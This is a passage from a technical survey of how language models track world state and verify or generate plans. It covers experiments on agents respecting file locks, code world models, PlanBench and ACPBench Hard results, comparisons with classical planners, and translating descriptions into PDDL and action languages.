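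Both main models have fewer than ten billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the leading models. Mouseli and Moayedi also tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Reasoning lowered the violation rate at every size, by 20.5 points in the 8-billion model but only 11.5 in the largest. The benefit could be smaller still in much larger models, if they make fewer mistakes without reasoning.

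### Notes that went out of date

A note about whether a file is locked is reliable only until the next toggle. To test what an agent does after that toggle, Mouseli and Moayedi chose 75 histories per model in which the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked. They then compared the agent's next command with and without a new toggle, which would lock the file.

When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, it moved the file in 36 cases without the toggle and in 31 with it, so it hardly responded to the change. The outdated notes made it less safe, since it moved the newly locked file in only ten cases without them in its prompt. When it reasoned first, the toggle reduced its moves from 52 to 21. Qwen3.5-9B's moves fell from 40 to one, often because it checked the file instead.

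In Qwen3-8B's 21 remaining mistakes, the same file had already changed at least once, and the model wrongly concluded in its reasoning that the file was now unlocked. In 11 of them, it even wrote that the job had toggled the file "again". The researchers then labelled each announcement with the command it followed and explained that every announcement was a separate event. This reduced unsafe moves from 26 to 13 in a new run. The labels gave no hint about the current state, so the model had probably been mixing up two similar events.

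### Actions that followed the wrong reasoning

A model's written reasoning might not influence what it does next. To test this, the researchers made pairs of histories that differed only in whether a log file was locked at the start. They let the model reason about each history, then swapped the two pieces of reasoning.

With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in 114 pairs. With the reasoning from the other history, it moved the file in 43 pairs, almost as often as when the file was unlocked (45 pairs), although its prompt still showed that the file was locked. Qwen3.5-9B behaved the same way.

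When the pairs included a toggle, Qwen3-8B still followed the swapped reasoning, but Qwen3.5-9B mostly didn't move the file in either version. Its reasoning made it more cautious without making it better at recognising files that the toggle had unlocked.

The conclusion of the reasoning seems to affect the agent's decision more than the facts it lists. When the researchers changed only the explicit statements about a lock, the decision to move the file changed in just one pair. One altered text listed alpha.log as unlocked but kept the instruction not to touch it, and the agent left the file alone.

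### Violations without a change to track

When Qwen3-8B answered without reasoning, most of its violations came from failing to apply the rule against touching locked files, rather than from losing track of changes. It targeted locked log files 112 times, and in 106 of these cases the last stated value was "locked" and no toggle had affected the file since. When asked directly about such locks, the model answered almost perfectly.

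Giving the model the correct state wasn't enough either. In another set of saved situations, an accurate table of all the locks, placed just before the command, lowered Qwen3-8B's violation rate from 49% to 32%, while the model's own reasoning lowered it to 6%. A row of dots as long as the reasoning had no clear effect. Much of the benefit of reasoning in this experiment therefore seems to come from checking a command against the rules, which is more a matter of executability than of projection.

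Reasoning also helped with changed locks. When a file's lock had changed, Qwen3-8B's answers tended to follow the old written value without reasoning, but usually followed the current one with reasoning.

### Wrong commands in a code world model

A model can also lose track of the state when it writes out every step. *Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) studies a model trained on records of running Python programs. The model predicts what a program will do by writing the next command, then the value of every variable, then the command after that.

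One test turns the five-room problem into a program that gives values to five variables and then rearranges them up to 128 times, with commands such as `a, b, c, d, e = c, e, b, a, d`. The model's accuracy fell as the programs grew longer and collapsed beyond 64 commands. A lack of layers can't explain this, because the model could read the complete previous state at every step.

Errors usually began when the model wrote a command that wasn't the next one in the program. Even if it then updated the variables correctly, all the later states were based on the wrong sequence of commands. When Rahmani supplied the correct command each time and the model only had to write the states, it got 90% of the final states right after 128 commands. That corresponds to more than 99.9% accuracy per update if errors are independent.

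The program was in the prompt, so the model only had to copy the next line. It probably lost its place among many similar lines, much as Qwen3-8B mixed up two toggles of the same file. Numbering the commands might help here too. Rahmani concludes that such models can track state for hundreds of steps when the commands are right, although the test ended at 128.

The model had other difficulties with ordinary programs. On CruxEval-O, a set of 800 short Python functions, it predicted 85% of the outputs correctly. Text strings made up 46% of the outputs but 73% of the wrong answers. Rahmani attributes this to the way text is split into tokens. The characters "-." form a single token when they stand alone, but that token doesn't appear among the tokens for "a-.-.b", so the model can fail to find those characters there.

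The model's accuracy on strings also fell quickly as programs got longer. It averaged 95% on the single string functions that Rahmani selected, but only 25% when a program applied five of them in a row. If the errors had been independent, it would have scored about 79%. Each function probably produced a less familiar string, which made the next step harder. With numbers, lists and other types of data, the model got all 70 five-step programs right.

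A few programs also produced records so long that the model ran out of space. Some of them contained loops that never ended.

### Preconditions and effects in trained planners

The code world model learned from records that included every state. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) asked what a model learns about preconditions and effects from only the actions in valid plans, and whether adding the states helps. They trained versions of Gemma 2 9B on Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks and on a simplified Logistics domain.

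The training plans came from a planning program, random series of possible actions, and random series that never returned to an earlier state. Some versions of the model trained on only a goal, a starting state and the actions. Others also trained on the state after every action and learned to write it out.

The researchers first trained simple classifiers to read the models' internal states. The classifiers could tell almost perfectly whether an action was possible, so the internal states contained information about preconditions. Information about effects was less complete. In models trained on random plans without written states, a classifier could identify whether the hand was empty but was much less accurate about which block was on which. As Emami and colleagues acknowledge, these results don't show whether the models use the information when they plan.

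Another test compared the probabilities that each model gave to different next actions. A model passed the test for a plan if it gave every possible action a higher probability than every impossible one.

| Domain and training plans | Goal reached: actions only | Goal reached: with states | Ranking passed: actions only | Ranking passed: with states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, random | 97% | 75% | 80% | 83% |
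| Blocksworld, random without repeats | 99% | 98% | 36% | 20% |
| Blocksworld, planning program | 100% | 92% | 9% | 19% |
| Logistics, random | 100% | 5% | 82% | 79% |
| Logistics, random without repeats | 100% | 2% | 33% | 27% |
| Logistics, planning program | 99% | 98% | 4% | 4% |

The models that learned from a planning program reached nearly every goal but almost always failed the ranking test. Efficient plans never include a pointless action, such as putting a block straight back where it was, so training on them does little to teach a model to give such an action a high probability. The test therefore measures both whether an action is possible and whether it resembles the training plans.

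Training on intermediate states did not consistently improve results, and in Logistics it made models trained on random plans fail almost every time. Emami and colleagues attribute the losses to the longer training texts, which may require more examples. When they added more random plans, the models that wrote states reached 97% of goals on average. The models without states did at least as well, and their scores were already so close to 100% that writing states could hardly have raised them.

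Larger problems would be a better test. The models that learned only from a planning program's actions reached 59% of goals with six blocks and 6% with ten. But the researchers didn't test the state-writing models on these problems, because their output would have been much longer than anything in training.

### Errors that written steps leave

Together, these experiments suggest that written steps mainly prevent errors that come from combining a long series of changes at once or from carrying out a planned action without checking it against the current state. But each written state still depends on the model choosing the right event and applying it correctly. If the model overlooks that stacking A on C makes C unstable, it will write down a wrong state and start the next step from it.

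To test how much error would remain if the changes were combined correctly, Lee had models read the room-swap documents in sections and list only who had swapped with whom, while an ordinary program kept track of the rooms. Seven models then got every document right, including four that had solved none of the 1,000-swap documents by reasoning. Two models with four billion parameters each still failed on two of the five longest documents. Between them they gave three wrong final answers, each because of a single misread swap among 1,000.

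A line such as "Ana and Ben swapped rooms" gives the exact change, but people often leave out such details. Lee also collected comments from public records of software projects, where someone might write "moving this to the next release" without naming the release. After training on similar comments, a four-billion-parameter model identified the new value in 68.8% of 500 cases, compared with 61.0% for guesses based on how often each value occurred.

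## Reasoning-trained models at projection and plan verification

Reasoning-trained models write out intermediate steps without a special prompt. They should do well at plan verification, because it consists of many simple checks in an order the plan already gives.

### A five-step plan with a hidden fault

Suppose the hand is holding block C, while A is on B and B is on the table. The goal is a tower with A on C and C on B. Someone proposes five actions.

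| Step | Action | Preconditions | Do they hold? | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | put down C | the hand holds C | yes | C is on the table and clear, and the hand is empty |
| 2 | unstack A from B | A is on B, A is clear, the hand is empty | yes | the hand holds A, and B is clear |
| 3 | stack A on C | the hand holds A, C is clear | yes | A is on C, C is no longer clear, and the hand is empty |
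| 4 | pick up C | C is on the table, C is clear, the hand is empty | no, because A is on C | |
| 5 | stack C on B | the hand holds C, B is clear | not reached | |

The plan fails at step 4 because C is no longer clear. Step 1 cleared it, but step 3 put A on top of it. If we ignore the preconditions and apply the effects of all five actions, A still ends up on C and C on B, as the goal requires, so only the executability check reveals the fault. A working plan needs seven steps because the hand has to put A on the table before it moves C.

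Finding the fault took nine comparisons between a precondition and the current state, and it required no choices. Kokel and colleagues give the complexity of checking a plan as O(|π||F|), so the work grows no faster than the number of actions in the plan times the number of fluents.

Finding a plan is harder because each choice of action affects which later actions are possible. Three blocks and a hand can be arranged in 22 ways, and ten blocks and a hand in about 105 million. In Blocksworld, putting every block on the table and then building the towers from the bottom up quickly gives a working plan, though often not the shortest. Planning problems in general have no known shortcut like this. Deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

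### GPT-4 as a checker of its own plans

Early language models were poor at finding plans. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's models on 600 PlanBench problems with three to five blocks. GPT-3 solved six and GPT-4 solved 210. GPT-4 solved 214 when the prompt showed it how to write out the state before and after each action, so written steps hardly helped a model without reasoning training.

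GPT-4 benefited much less from checking its own plans than from having a program check them, even though checking a plan is easier than finding one. Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, had GPT-4 propose a Blocksworld plan, check it and try again, for up to 15 rounds. It solved 55 of 100 problems this way, compared with 40 in a single attempt. When VAL, a program that validates PDDL plans, did the checking instead, GPT-4 solved 88.

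GPT-4 approved 92 of its 100 final plans, and 38 of these were invalid. The final set contained 45 invalid plans, so GPT-4 accepted 84% of them. This probably overstates how often it would accept an invalid plan in general, because the process stopped as soon as GPT-4 approved a plan, and most of the invalid plans it correctly rejected were therefore not in the final set. For someone relying on the system, the share of approved plans that were invalid, 41%, is more useful.

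GPT-4 could also be too strict when checking its own answers. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested it on planning, an arithmetic puzzle and graph colouring. Self-checking lowered its scores in almost every domain because GPT-4 rejected many correct solutions. Asking it the same question again until an outside program confirmed that an answer was correct worked much better, even without feedback on earlier attempts.

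Stechly and colleagues argue that the difference in computational difficulty shouldn't matter for a language model if it works by approximate retrieval, that is, by producing text similar to its training data. Such a model wouldn't carry out the checking procedure, so a shorter procedure wouldn't help it. This is a reasonable explanation for GPT-4's results, but it applies less well to a model that writes out and checks every step. The self-critique prompt in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) requires such a check and allows three verdicts: the plan is correct, the plan is wrong, or the goal is not reached.

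### o1 on PlanBench

OpenAI's o1-preview was the first model to do well on PlanBench's basic Blocksworld problems. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) tested o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini on finding plans.

| Problems | Number | o1-preview | o1-mini | Average time for o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks | 600 | 97.8% | 56.6% | 40 seconds |
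| The same with misleading words | 600 | 52.8% | 19.1% | 83 seconds |
| The same with random strings | 600 | 37.3% | 3.5% | 111 seconds |
| Logistics | 200 | 94% | not tested | 84 seconds |
| Logistics with random strings | 200 | 52% | not tested | 167 seconds |

The best earlier model, Llama 3.1 405B, had solved 62.6% of the plain Blocksworld problems. The planning program Fast Downward solved every problem in the table, in just over a tenth of a second each.

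The plain problems need at most 16 steps. On 110 larger ones, with 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 steps, o1-preview's success rate fell to 23.6%.

The researchers also made 100 of the small problems impossible by adding a goal that conflicted with the others. o1-preview recognised 27 of them as impossible, returned an empty plan for 19 and gave a full plan for the other 54. Any plan for an impossible problem must contain an impossible action or miss part of the goal, so a reliable check would have caught all 54. When the problems used random names, o1-preview also wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible.

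### ACPBench Hard task by task

Plan generation combines several judgements, which ACPBench Hard tests separately. The table gives the scores Kokel and colleagues reported for four models, and newer results for the open model Qwen3.5-27B from *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

| Task | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3.5-27B |
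|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progression: list what an action changes | 78% | 70% | 89% | 77% | 76% |
| Applicability: list all possible actions | 25% | 38% | 44% | 5% | 39% |
| Validation: find the first impossible action | 62% | 78% | 26% | 53% | 93% |
| Next action: name one that brings the goal closer | 55% | 64% | 80% | 36% | |
| Justification: remove unnecessary actions | 54% | 44% | 46% | 52% | |
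| Landmarks: name a fact that every plan must make true | 29% | 38% | 56% | 20% | 54% |
| Reachability: name a fact that can never become true | 32% | 60% | 66% | 24% | 57% |
| Action reachability: name an action that can never become possible | 1% | 6% | 12% | 1% | 7% |

Projection over a single action is fairly easy for these models, but some of o1-preview's mistakes were familiar. In one case it reported a spurious change, that sending rock data to a lander would empty the rover's store of rocks. In another it overlooked that a block becomes clear when the hand stacks it on another.

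The low validation score for o1-preview is misleading, because the model would have scored about 90% instead of 26% if answers off by one position had counted as correct. In the five-step plan above, for example, it might have noticed that C wasn't clear but answered "3" or "5" instead of "4". The exact position matters for repairing a plan but not for knowing whether the plan works.

DeepSeek-R1 did worse than DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built on, in six of the eight tasks. A likely reason is the limit of 1,000 tokens per answer, since R1 often reasons at greater length. But a higher limit isn't always enough, as OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had a limit of 4,000 tokens and scored 70% on validation but 0% on applicability.

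Qwen3.5-27B found the first impossible action in 93% of the plans but scored 39% on applicability, which requires listing every possible action. It could hardly have done so well on the plans without being able to judge whether a given action was executable, so its lower applicability score probably reflects the need for a complete list, as GPT-4o's did.

Huang and colleagues found a similar division across 11 open models. Larger models and longer reasoning improved progression, applicability and validation, but helped much less on tasks about reachable facts and actions. Those tasks require a model to consider many possible futures, whereas validation requires it to follow only one. When the researchers gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete list of reachable facts, its reachability score rose from 57% to 70%. A list altered to support a wrong answer lowered the score to 36%.

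The study left out the latest proprietary models of the time, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so its results don't show whether those models have the same weaknesses.

### Frontier models against planning programs

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used much larger problems. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. Each language model had one attempt per problem and no tools, and VAL checked the plans. The planning programs had 30 minutes and eight gibibytes of memory per problem.

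| Model or program | Problems solved out of 360 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 |
| DecStar (planning program) | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 |
| LAMA (planning program) | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 |

Scorpion Maidu and DecStar each won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's result is a real change from 2023. But its lead depends on the domain. It solved all 45 problems in Spanner, where someone collects spanners to tighten nuts, while Scorpion Maidu solved 30. In Rovers, which involves coordinating planetary vehicles, Gemini solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31.

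The planning programs also need far fewer computing resources. They run on one processor core and typically need seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 alone requires over 1,000 gibibytes of graphics memory. The language models also do not guarantee a valid plan, so their users still need a validator.

This study measured only plan generation, but a valid plan shows that every action in it was executable. An invalid plan can fail for several reasons. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) examined such failures in four models, on problems that needed 2 to 30 actions. Most plans didn't work, and impossible actions were the most common reason. Some prompting strategies and agent designs cost 20 to 30 times as much as others without raising average success. The choice of model affected success more, which may explain why these results are so much worse than Gemini's.

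### What disguised names show about recall

Language models usually do worse when random strings replace the familiar names in a planning problem, but the loss has become much smaller.

| Model | Problems | Solved with familiar names | Solved with random names | Second figure as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 600 from PlanBench | 206 | 12 | 6% |
| o1-preview | 600 from PlanBench | 587 | 224 | 38% |
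| DeepSeek-R1 | 360 from eight domains | 157 | 93 | 59% |
| GPT-5 | 360 from eight domains | 205 | 152 | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 360 from eight domains | 245 | 231 | 94% |

Names can help a model in several ways, so a large loss doesn't necessarily mean that it was recalling solutions to familiar problems. A word such as "clear" reminds a reader what has to be true before a hand can lift a block, even in a problem the reader has never seen. Random strings are also harder to copy than ordinary words. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gradually disguised the same 40 Blocksworld problems for Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model. The number it solved fell from 27 to 16 because it produced both impossible actions and badly formed ones. The badly formed actions may be copying errors rather than planning errors.

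A small loss doesn't rule out recall either. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised a disguised domain from its structure, such as Sokoban from a grid with objects to push. It could then use information about Sokoban from its training despite the new names.

Corrêa and colleagues found such recognition in four domains and never in the other four. With random names, the number of problems Gemini solved fell from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. If its success with random names had depended mainly on recognising the domain, the drop should have been much larger in the domains it didn't recognise. Gemini is also unlikely to have recalled individual solutions, because the problems were new. It may still have learned general strategies from similar problems, such as putting all the blocks on the table first, but using a known strategy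 on a new problem is a normal part of planning.

These small differences are weak evidence, since each model had only one attempt. Gemini 3 Pro even solved more Blocksworld problems with random names (39) than with familiar ones (35).

### Reasoning errors or output limits

Models still fail on many long problems. They may reason badly about large problems, or they may run out of room to write down reasoning that would otherwise have worked.

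The results for o1-preview favour the first explanation. A 40-step plan takes only a few hundred tokens to write, so the length of the answer was not the obstacle. Rare, independent slips do not explain the fall from 97.8% to 23.6% either. If the small problems took nine steps on average, 97.8% corresponds to about 99.75% accuracy per step. At that rate, o1-preview should have solved more than 90% of the 30-step problems. Each step must have become harder as the number of blocks and possible actions grew. *LLM-BabyBench* (2025) suggests one way this could happen. In its grid world, models checked possible routes but kept no record of the ones they had ruled out. This explanation is untested and based mainly on a close reading of one response.

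Output limits matter more for the largest problems. Suppose a model tracked 477 blocks by writing five tokens about each one after every action. A plan with 1,000 actions would require about 2.4 million tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens, which it sometimes reached on disguised problems. It could solve such a large problem only by taking shortcuts, such as writing down just what changed.

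Shortcuts can work very well, even for long plans. GPT-5 found a valid plan with 1,729 steps in Miconic, where an elevator carries passengers to their floors. The number of steps alone is a poor measure of difficulty, because such a plan can repeat a few actions for each passenger and may need less reasoning than a much shorter plan whose choices interfere with each other.

The amount of reasoning a model does can also change its score a lot. *PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) uses Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places. Each move has a precondition, that certain places hold enough tokens, and making the move removes and adds tokens. The questions include finding the fewest moves that will bring enough tokens to a place, and deciding whether the system can ever get stuck. GPT-5.6 Sol answered them at three reasoning-effort settings.

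| Reasoning effort | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 82.7% | 52.5% | 31.3% |
| High | 92.9% | 81.4% | 59.8% |
| Extra high | 96.4% | 90.9% | 77.8% |

With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol answered over three-quarters of the hard questions, though at the medium setting it seemed barely able to do them. Guessing would give about 25%. This supports the view that some apparent reasoning failures depend on how much computation a model uses, but it doesn't show that still more would eliminate the remaining errors. Claude Opus 5 scored about the same on the hard questions at high effort (71.8%) as at extra high (71.7%).

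Researchers could help settle this dispute by giving models complete plans for the problems they can't solve and asking whether the plans work. Verifying a plan requires tracking the same states as finding one, but no search. If a model could verify a 1,000-step plan but not find one, its difficulty would be with search. If it could do neither, researchers would also need to record whether it had reached its output limit.

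*On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) trained small transformers only to verify plans, using plans with 11 to 100 actions, and tested them on longer ones. They remained accurate in some restricted domains, including one where no action makes a fact false, so no step can destroy a later step's precondition. Accuracy fell in the standard version of the Colors domain, where every action is always possible and a plan can fail only by missing its goal. The errors there must therefore have come from projection or from the final comparison with the goal.

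### Which tests are nearly solved

TRAC was already too easy for GPT-4o, and even the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 100% on projection, executability and plan verification with the step-by-step method from *ProRAC*. Top scores on PlanBench's plain Blocksworld problems have been close to the maximum since o1-preview, and so are top scores on PetriBench's easy questions. On ACPBench Hard, Qwen3.5-27B reached 96% on validation when it could use notes on its earlier attempts, which leaves little room for improvement.

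Published scores on the harder tests leave room for improvement, but they may lag behind current ability. PetriBench includes GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, but neither has been tested on ACPBench Hard or the 360 planning problems, so it is unknown how well the newest models would list every possible action or verify a plan with hundreds of steps.

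## Translating descriptions into PDDL and action languages

A language model that checks a long plan by itself can make a mistake at any step. A planning program applies its rules exactly, but it can't process English descriptions. Many researchers therefore combine the two. The language model translates a description into formal rules, a solver works out the states or searches for a plan, and the language model turns the result back into words. When the final answer is wrong, the error is usually in the translation into formal rules.

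### A towel in a pool

Lierler (2019), in *Strong Equivalence and Program's Structure in Arguing Essential Equivalence between Logic Programs*, uses a small domain that shows how such rules work. It has two fluents, whether an object is in water and whether it is wet, and one action, putting the object in water. In the action language C, the domain takes three lines:

```
putInWater causes inWater
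caused wet if inWater
inertial inWater, ¬inWater, wet, ¬wet
```

The first line gives the direct effect of the action. The second gives the indirect effect as a one-way causal rule. The third states that each of the four facts persists unless something changes it.

Suppose a user writes, "My towel was dry and lying beside the pool, and then I dropped it in. Is it wet now?" The language model has to produce the three rules, the starting state (¬inWater, ¬wet) and the action. The solver then looks for the next state among the four combinations of the two fluents. The second rule excludes the one where the towel is in water but dry. The solver accepts one of the other three only if it contains exactly the facts that the rules cause.

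| Candidate | Facts that the rules cause | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|
| out of the water, dry | in the water (direct effect), out of the water and dry (inertia) | no |
| out of the water, wet | in the water (direct effect), out of the water (inertia) | no |
| in the water, wet | in the water (direct effect), wet (indirect effect) | yes |

The towel is therefore in the water and wet, and the language model can answer "yes".

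A second action has the rule "takeOut causes ¬inWater". After someone takes the towel out, the solver derives that the towel is out of the water and still wet. No rule covers a wet towel out of the water, so it stays wet by inertia.

Solvers for these languages usually translate the rules into answer set programming. *Action Language BC+* describes a newer language, BC+, in which inertia becomes a rule that a fluent *may* keep its value from one moment to the next. Another rule requires every fluent to have exactly one value at each moment. A fluent therefore keeps its old value unless some rule gives it a new one. Each solution of the program is a possible history, so a solver can use the same rules with different queries to predict a result, find a plan or work out what must have been true earlier.

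### What the solver can't add

The solver handles the frame problem if the translation includes the inertia rule. If the language model omits that rule, a dry towel that nobody touches has no next state, because no other rule makes it dry. This omission is easier to notice than a fluent for which inertia is the wrong default. The amount of water in a leaking container, for example, goes down when nobody does anything. BC+ lets an author write a different default for such cases, but the author has to realise that one is needed.

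The solver can derive indirect effects only if the translation includes the rule that links the facts. Without the second line of the towel domain, it would conclude that the towel is in the pool and dry, and its output would show no sign of a mistake.

Unstated preconditions are the hardest of the three. If the towel is in a sealed plastic bag, it stays dry, and if the pool has a cover, the towel never reaches the water. An author can write "nonexecutable putInWater if covered", and the solver will apply this rule every time, but it can't supply the rule if the author leaves it out. A language model might add it during translation, since its training data includes a lot of text about pools. The qualification problem remains, but it now arises while the rules are being written.

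### LLM+AL and the missionaries

In *LLM+AL*, Ishay and Lee (2025) tested such a pipeline with BC+. They chose an action language because PDDL is less suited to indirect effects and to defaults other than inertia. For example, one rule can make the location of a banana follow that of the monkey holding it, whatever action moves the monkey.

OpenAI's o1-preview did the translation in stages. It first named the objects, fluents and actions, then wrote out the relevant knowledge in English, including unstated facts, such as that crossing a river changes the boat's location. Next it turned each sentence into a rule and the question into a query. Finally, it revised the program using the solver's output, including error messages that helped it fix the syntax. It also wrote small test queries and noted whether each should have a solution.

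One of these tests came from the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. Three of each have to cross a river in a boat for two, and cannibals may never outnumber missionaries on either bank. The model predicted that a missionary couldn't make the first crossing alone, and the solver's result matched. That crossing would leave two missionaries with three cannibals, so the state constraint produced a precondition that wasn't in the rules about boats.

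The main benchmark was the missionaries and cannibals puzzle and 16 of the variants that McCarthy devised to test whether a program can take a new fact into account. In one variant, only one missionary and one cannibal can row, and in another the river has an island. Ishay and Lee added 13 other problems: river crossings, the Tower of Hanoi and Sudoku.

| Method | Missionaries and cannibals (17) | Other puzzles (13) |
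|---|---|---|
| LLM+AL, using o1-preview | 7 | 8 |
| o1-preview alone | 7 | 5 |
| ChatGPT-4 writing Python programs | 5 | 8 |
| ChatGPT-4 alone | 3 | 5 |
| Claude 3 Opus alone | 0 | 1 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra alone | 0 | 1 |

The fairest comparison is between the first two rows, which use the same language model. The solver didn't raise the score on the missionary puzzles. It helped on Sudoku and the longer Tower of Hanoi problems, where the rules are simple and the search is long. In McCarthy's variants, the hard part is expressing the new fact correctly, which the solver can't help with.

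The revision step shows this even more clearly.

| | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that run | 7 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Programs that give the right answer | 5 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Errors in declarations | 32 | 12 |
| Errors in rules | 31 | 25 |
| Errors in queries | 7 | 5 |

Most of the errors that disappeared were undeclared names and faulty declarations, which a solver can report. Most rule errors remained. In 12 cases a necessary rule was still missing, in eight a rule misstated part of the problem, and in five the model had added a restriction that the problem did not contain. In the variant with two rowers, for instance, it forbade them from being in the boat together.

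People then corrected the remaining programs by hand. The ten unsolved missionary puzzles needed 3.1 corrections on average and the five other puzzles 2.2, after which all 30 answers were right. But when Ishay and Lee spent 50 rounds pointing out errors in ChatGPT-4's own plans, it kept making them. A rule is easier to correct because it stays corrected, whereas ChatGPT-4 could break the same constraint again in its next plan. However, the person correcting the rule has to know BC+ and notice the error. The language models are from 2024, and newer ones would probably need fewer corrections.

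### GPT-4 as an author of PDDL

In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write 41 PDDL actions for three domains: a household robot, Logistics and Tyreworld, which is about changing wheels. GPT-4 received a short English description of each action and wrote its preconditions and effects. It could define new fluents as it went, and it went through all the actions twice so that it could improve earlier actions using fluents defined for later ones.

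PDDL experts found 59 errors in GPT-4's output, 53 of them in the household domain. Three were syntax errors, and the others included missing preconditions and effects. For example, when GPT-4 described picking up an object from a piece of furniture, it didn't require that nothing be stacked on the object, even though it had defined the fluents for stacking. This precondition corresponds to "A is clear" in Blocksworld. GPT-3.5 Turbo made more than 350 errors.

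GPT-4 then corrected all its errors in response to feedback in English, such as a comment that an item can't be picked up once it has been mashed. Fixing the 56 factual errors took 59 comments, because one comment had to be repeated and GPT-4 twice introduced a new error. GPT-4 used corrections well, but a person had to find nearly every mistake first.

With the corrected domains, the planning program Fast Downward found valid plans for 95% of the household tasks and all the Logistics tasks. It failed only when GPT-4 had mistranslated the goal. GPT-4 alone found valid plans for 15% of the household tasks and none of the Logistics tasks, or 48% and 33% with a validator's feedback on its errors. Fast Downward's valid plans weren't always sensible. The planner sometimes put an unused knife on a toaster because no rule discouraged it.

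### Valid, solvable and wrong

A translation can be valid PDDL, and even have a solution, but still not match what the user meant. In the earlier three-block world, for example, if A starts on B and the user wants B on A, the translated goal can be wrong in several ways.

| Translated goal | What can detect the error |
|---|---|
| `(on B A` | a parser, because a bracket is missing |
| `(on B)` | a comparison with the domain, where "on" needs two blocks |
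| `(and (on B A) (on A B))` | a planner, because no plan can achieve both |
| `(on A B)` | only a comparison with the user's request |

The last error is the most dangerous because validation doesn't catch it. A is already on B, so the planner returns an empty plan, and a validator confirms that the plan reaches the goal. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) makes the same point about parsers, whose error messages help a language model fix its syntax but don't show whether the domain fits the description.

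*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) combines all four kinds of check in one pipeline. The domain is given, and the language model writes the problem file, which contains the objects, the starting state and the goal. A parser, a domain checker, a planner and a validator examine the file. A separate language model call then compares the file with the English description. If any check fails, the model gets the feedback and tries again, up to three attempts in all.

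The researchers also compared the accepted files with reference files that the pipeline never saw. Passing every check did not mean that a file matched its reference. In the main experiments, GPT-4.1 mini both wrote the files and compared them with the descriptions, so it may have misread the same sentence twice. But more runs with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 showed the same general pattern. The gap between passing the checks and matching the reference was clearest in problems with numbers and durations.

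Some mismatches are harmless. If the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C, adding "C is on the table" doesn't change what the goal means, because C could not be anywhere else. Comparing the listed facts would still show a mismatch. Rosa and colleagues could test for equivalent meaning in only a few domains, so the mismatch rate in the others overstates the real error rate.

### Repairs that work on paper

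The same distinction matters when a language model has to repair a faulty problem. In *Can LLMs Fix Issues with Reasoning Models?*, Caglar, Belhaj and colleagues (2023) deleted one to four facts from the starting states of solvable problems so that no plan remained, then asked GPT-4 for the most reasonable changes that would make a plan possible. In a robot vacuum domain, for example, moving a chair out of the way is reasonable, but removing a wall isn't.

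GPT-4's changes made 399 of the 564 problems solvable, but only 136 of these repairs were reasonable. In Logistics, it made 65 of 69 problems solvable, but only one repair was reasonable. When the prompt also included a plan that should work, GPT-4 successfully repaired 493 of 563 problems, and 264 of these repairs were reasonable. The plan probably helped by showing which facts it relied on.

These repairs changed only the starting state, so they don't show how well GPT-4 could find a missing precondition or effect, as in the kitchen domain that had no action for switching on the microwave. A planner would give little help with a missing precondition anyway. Removing a precondition never makes a solvable problem unsolvable, so the planner would return a plan that fails in reality.

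### How accurate are translations now?

How well a language model translates descriptions into PDDL depends mostly on how much it has to translate. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models from 2025 on the easiest version of the task, in which the prompt included the domain and the list of objects and the model had to translate only the goal. Employees of a company that uses planning to test video games wrote the 90 goals. Most of these employees had not seen the domains or written PDDL before. Half of the goals were impossible to express with the available fluents and objects, and the correct response to those was to say so.

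All six models scored well, from 92% for GPT-4.1 to 96% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only one answer in the experiment had invalid syntax. The most common error for nearly every model was writing a goal for a request that the domain couldn't express, which happened two to four times per model. Such a goal can lead to a valid plan for something the user didn't ask for. The models made many more of these errors with an earlier version of the prompt, before the researchers added reasons why a goal might be inexpressible.

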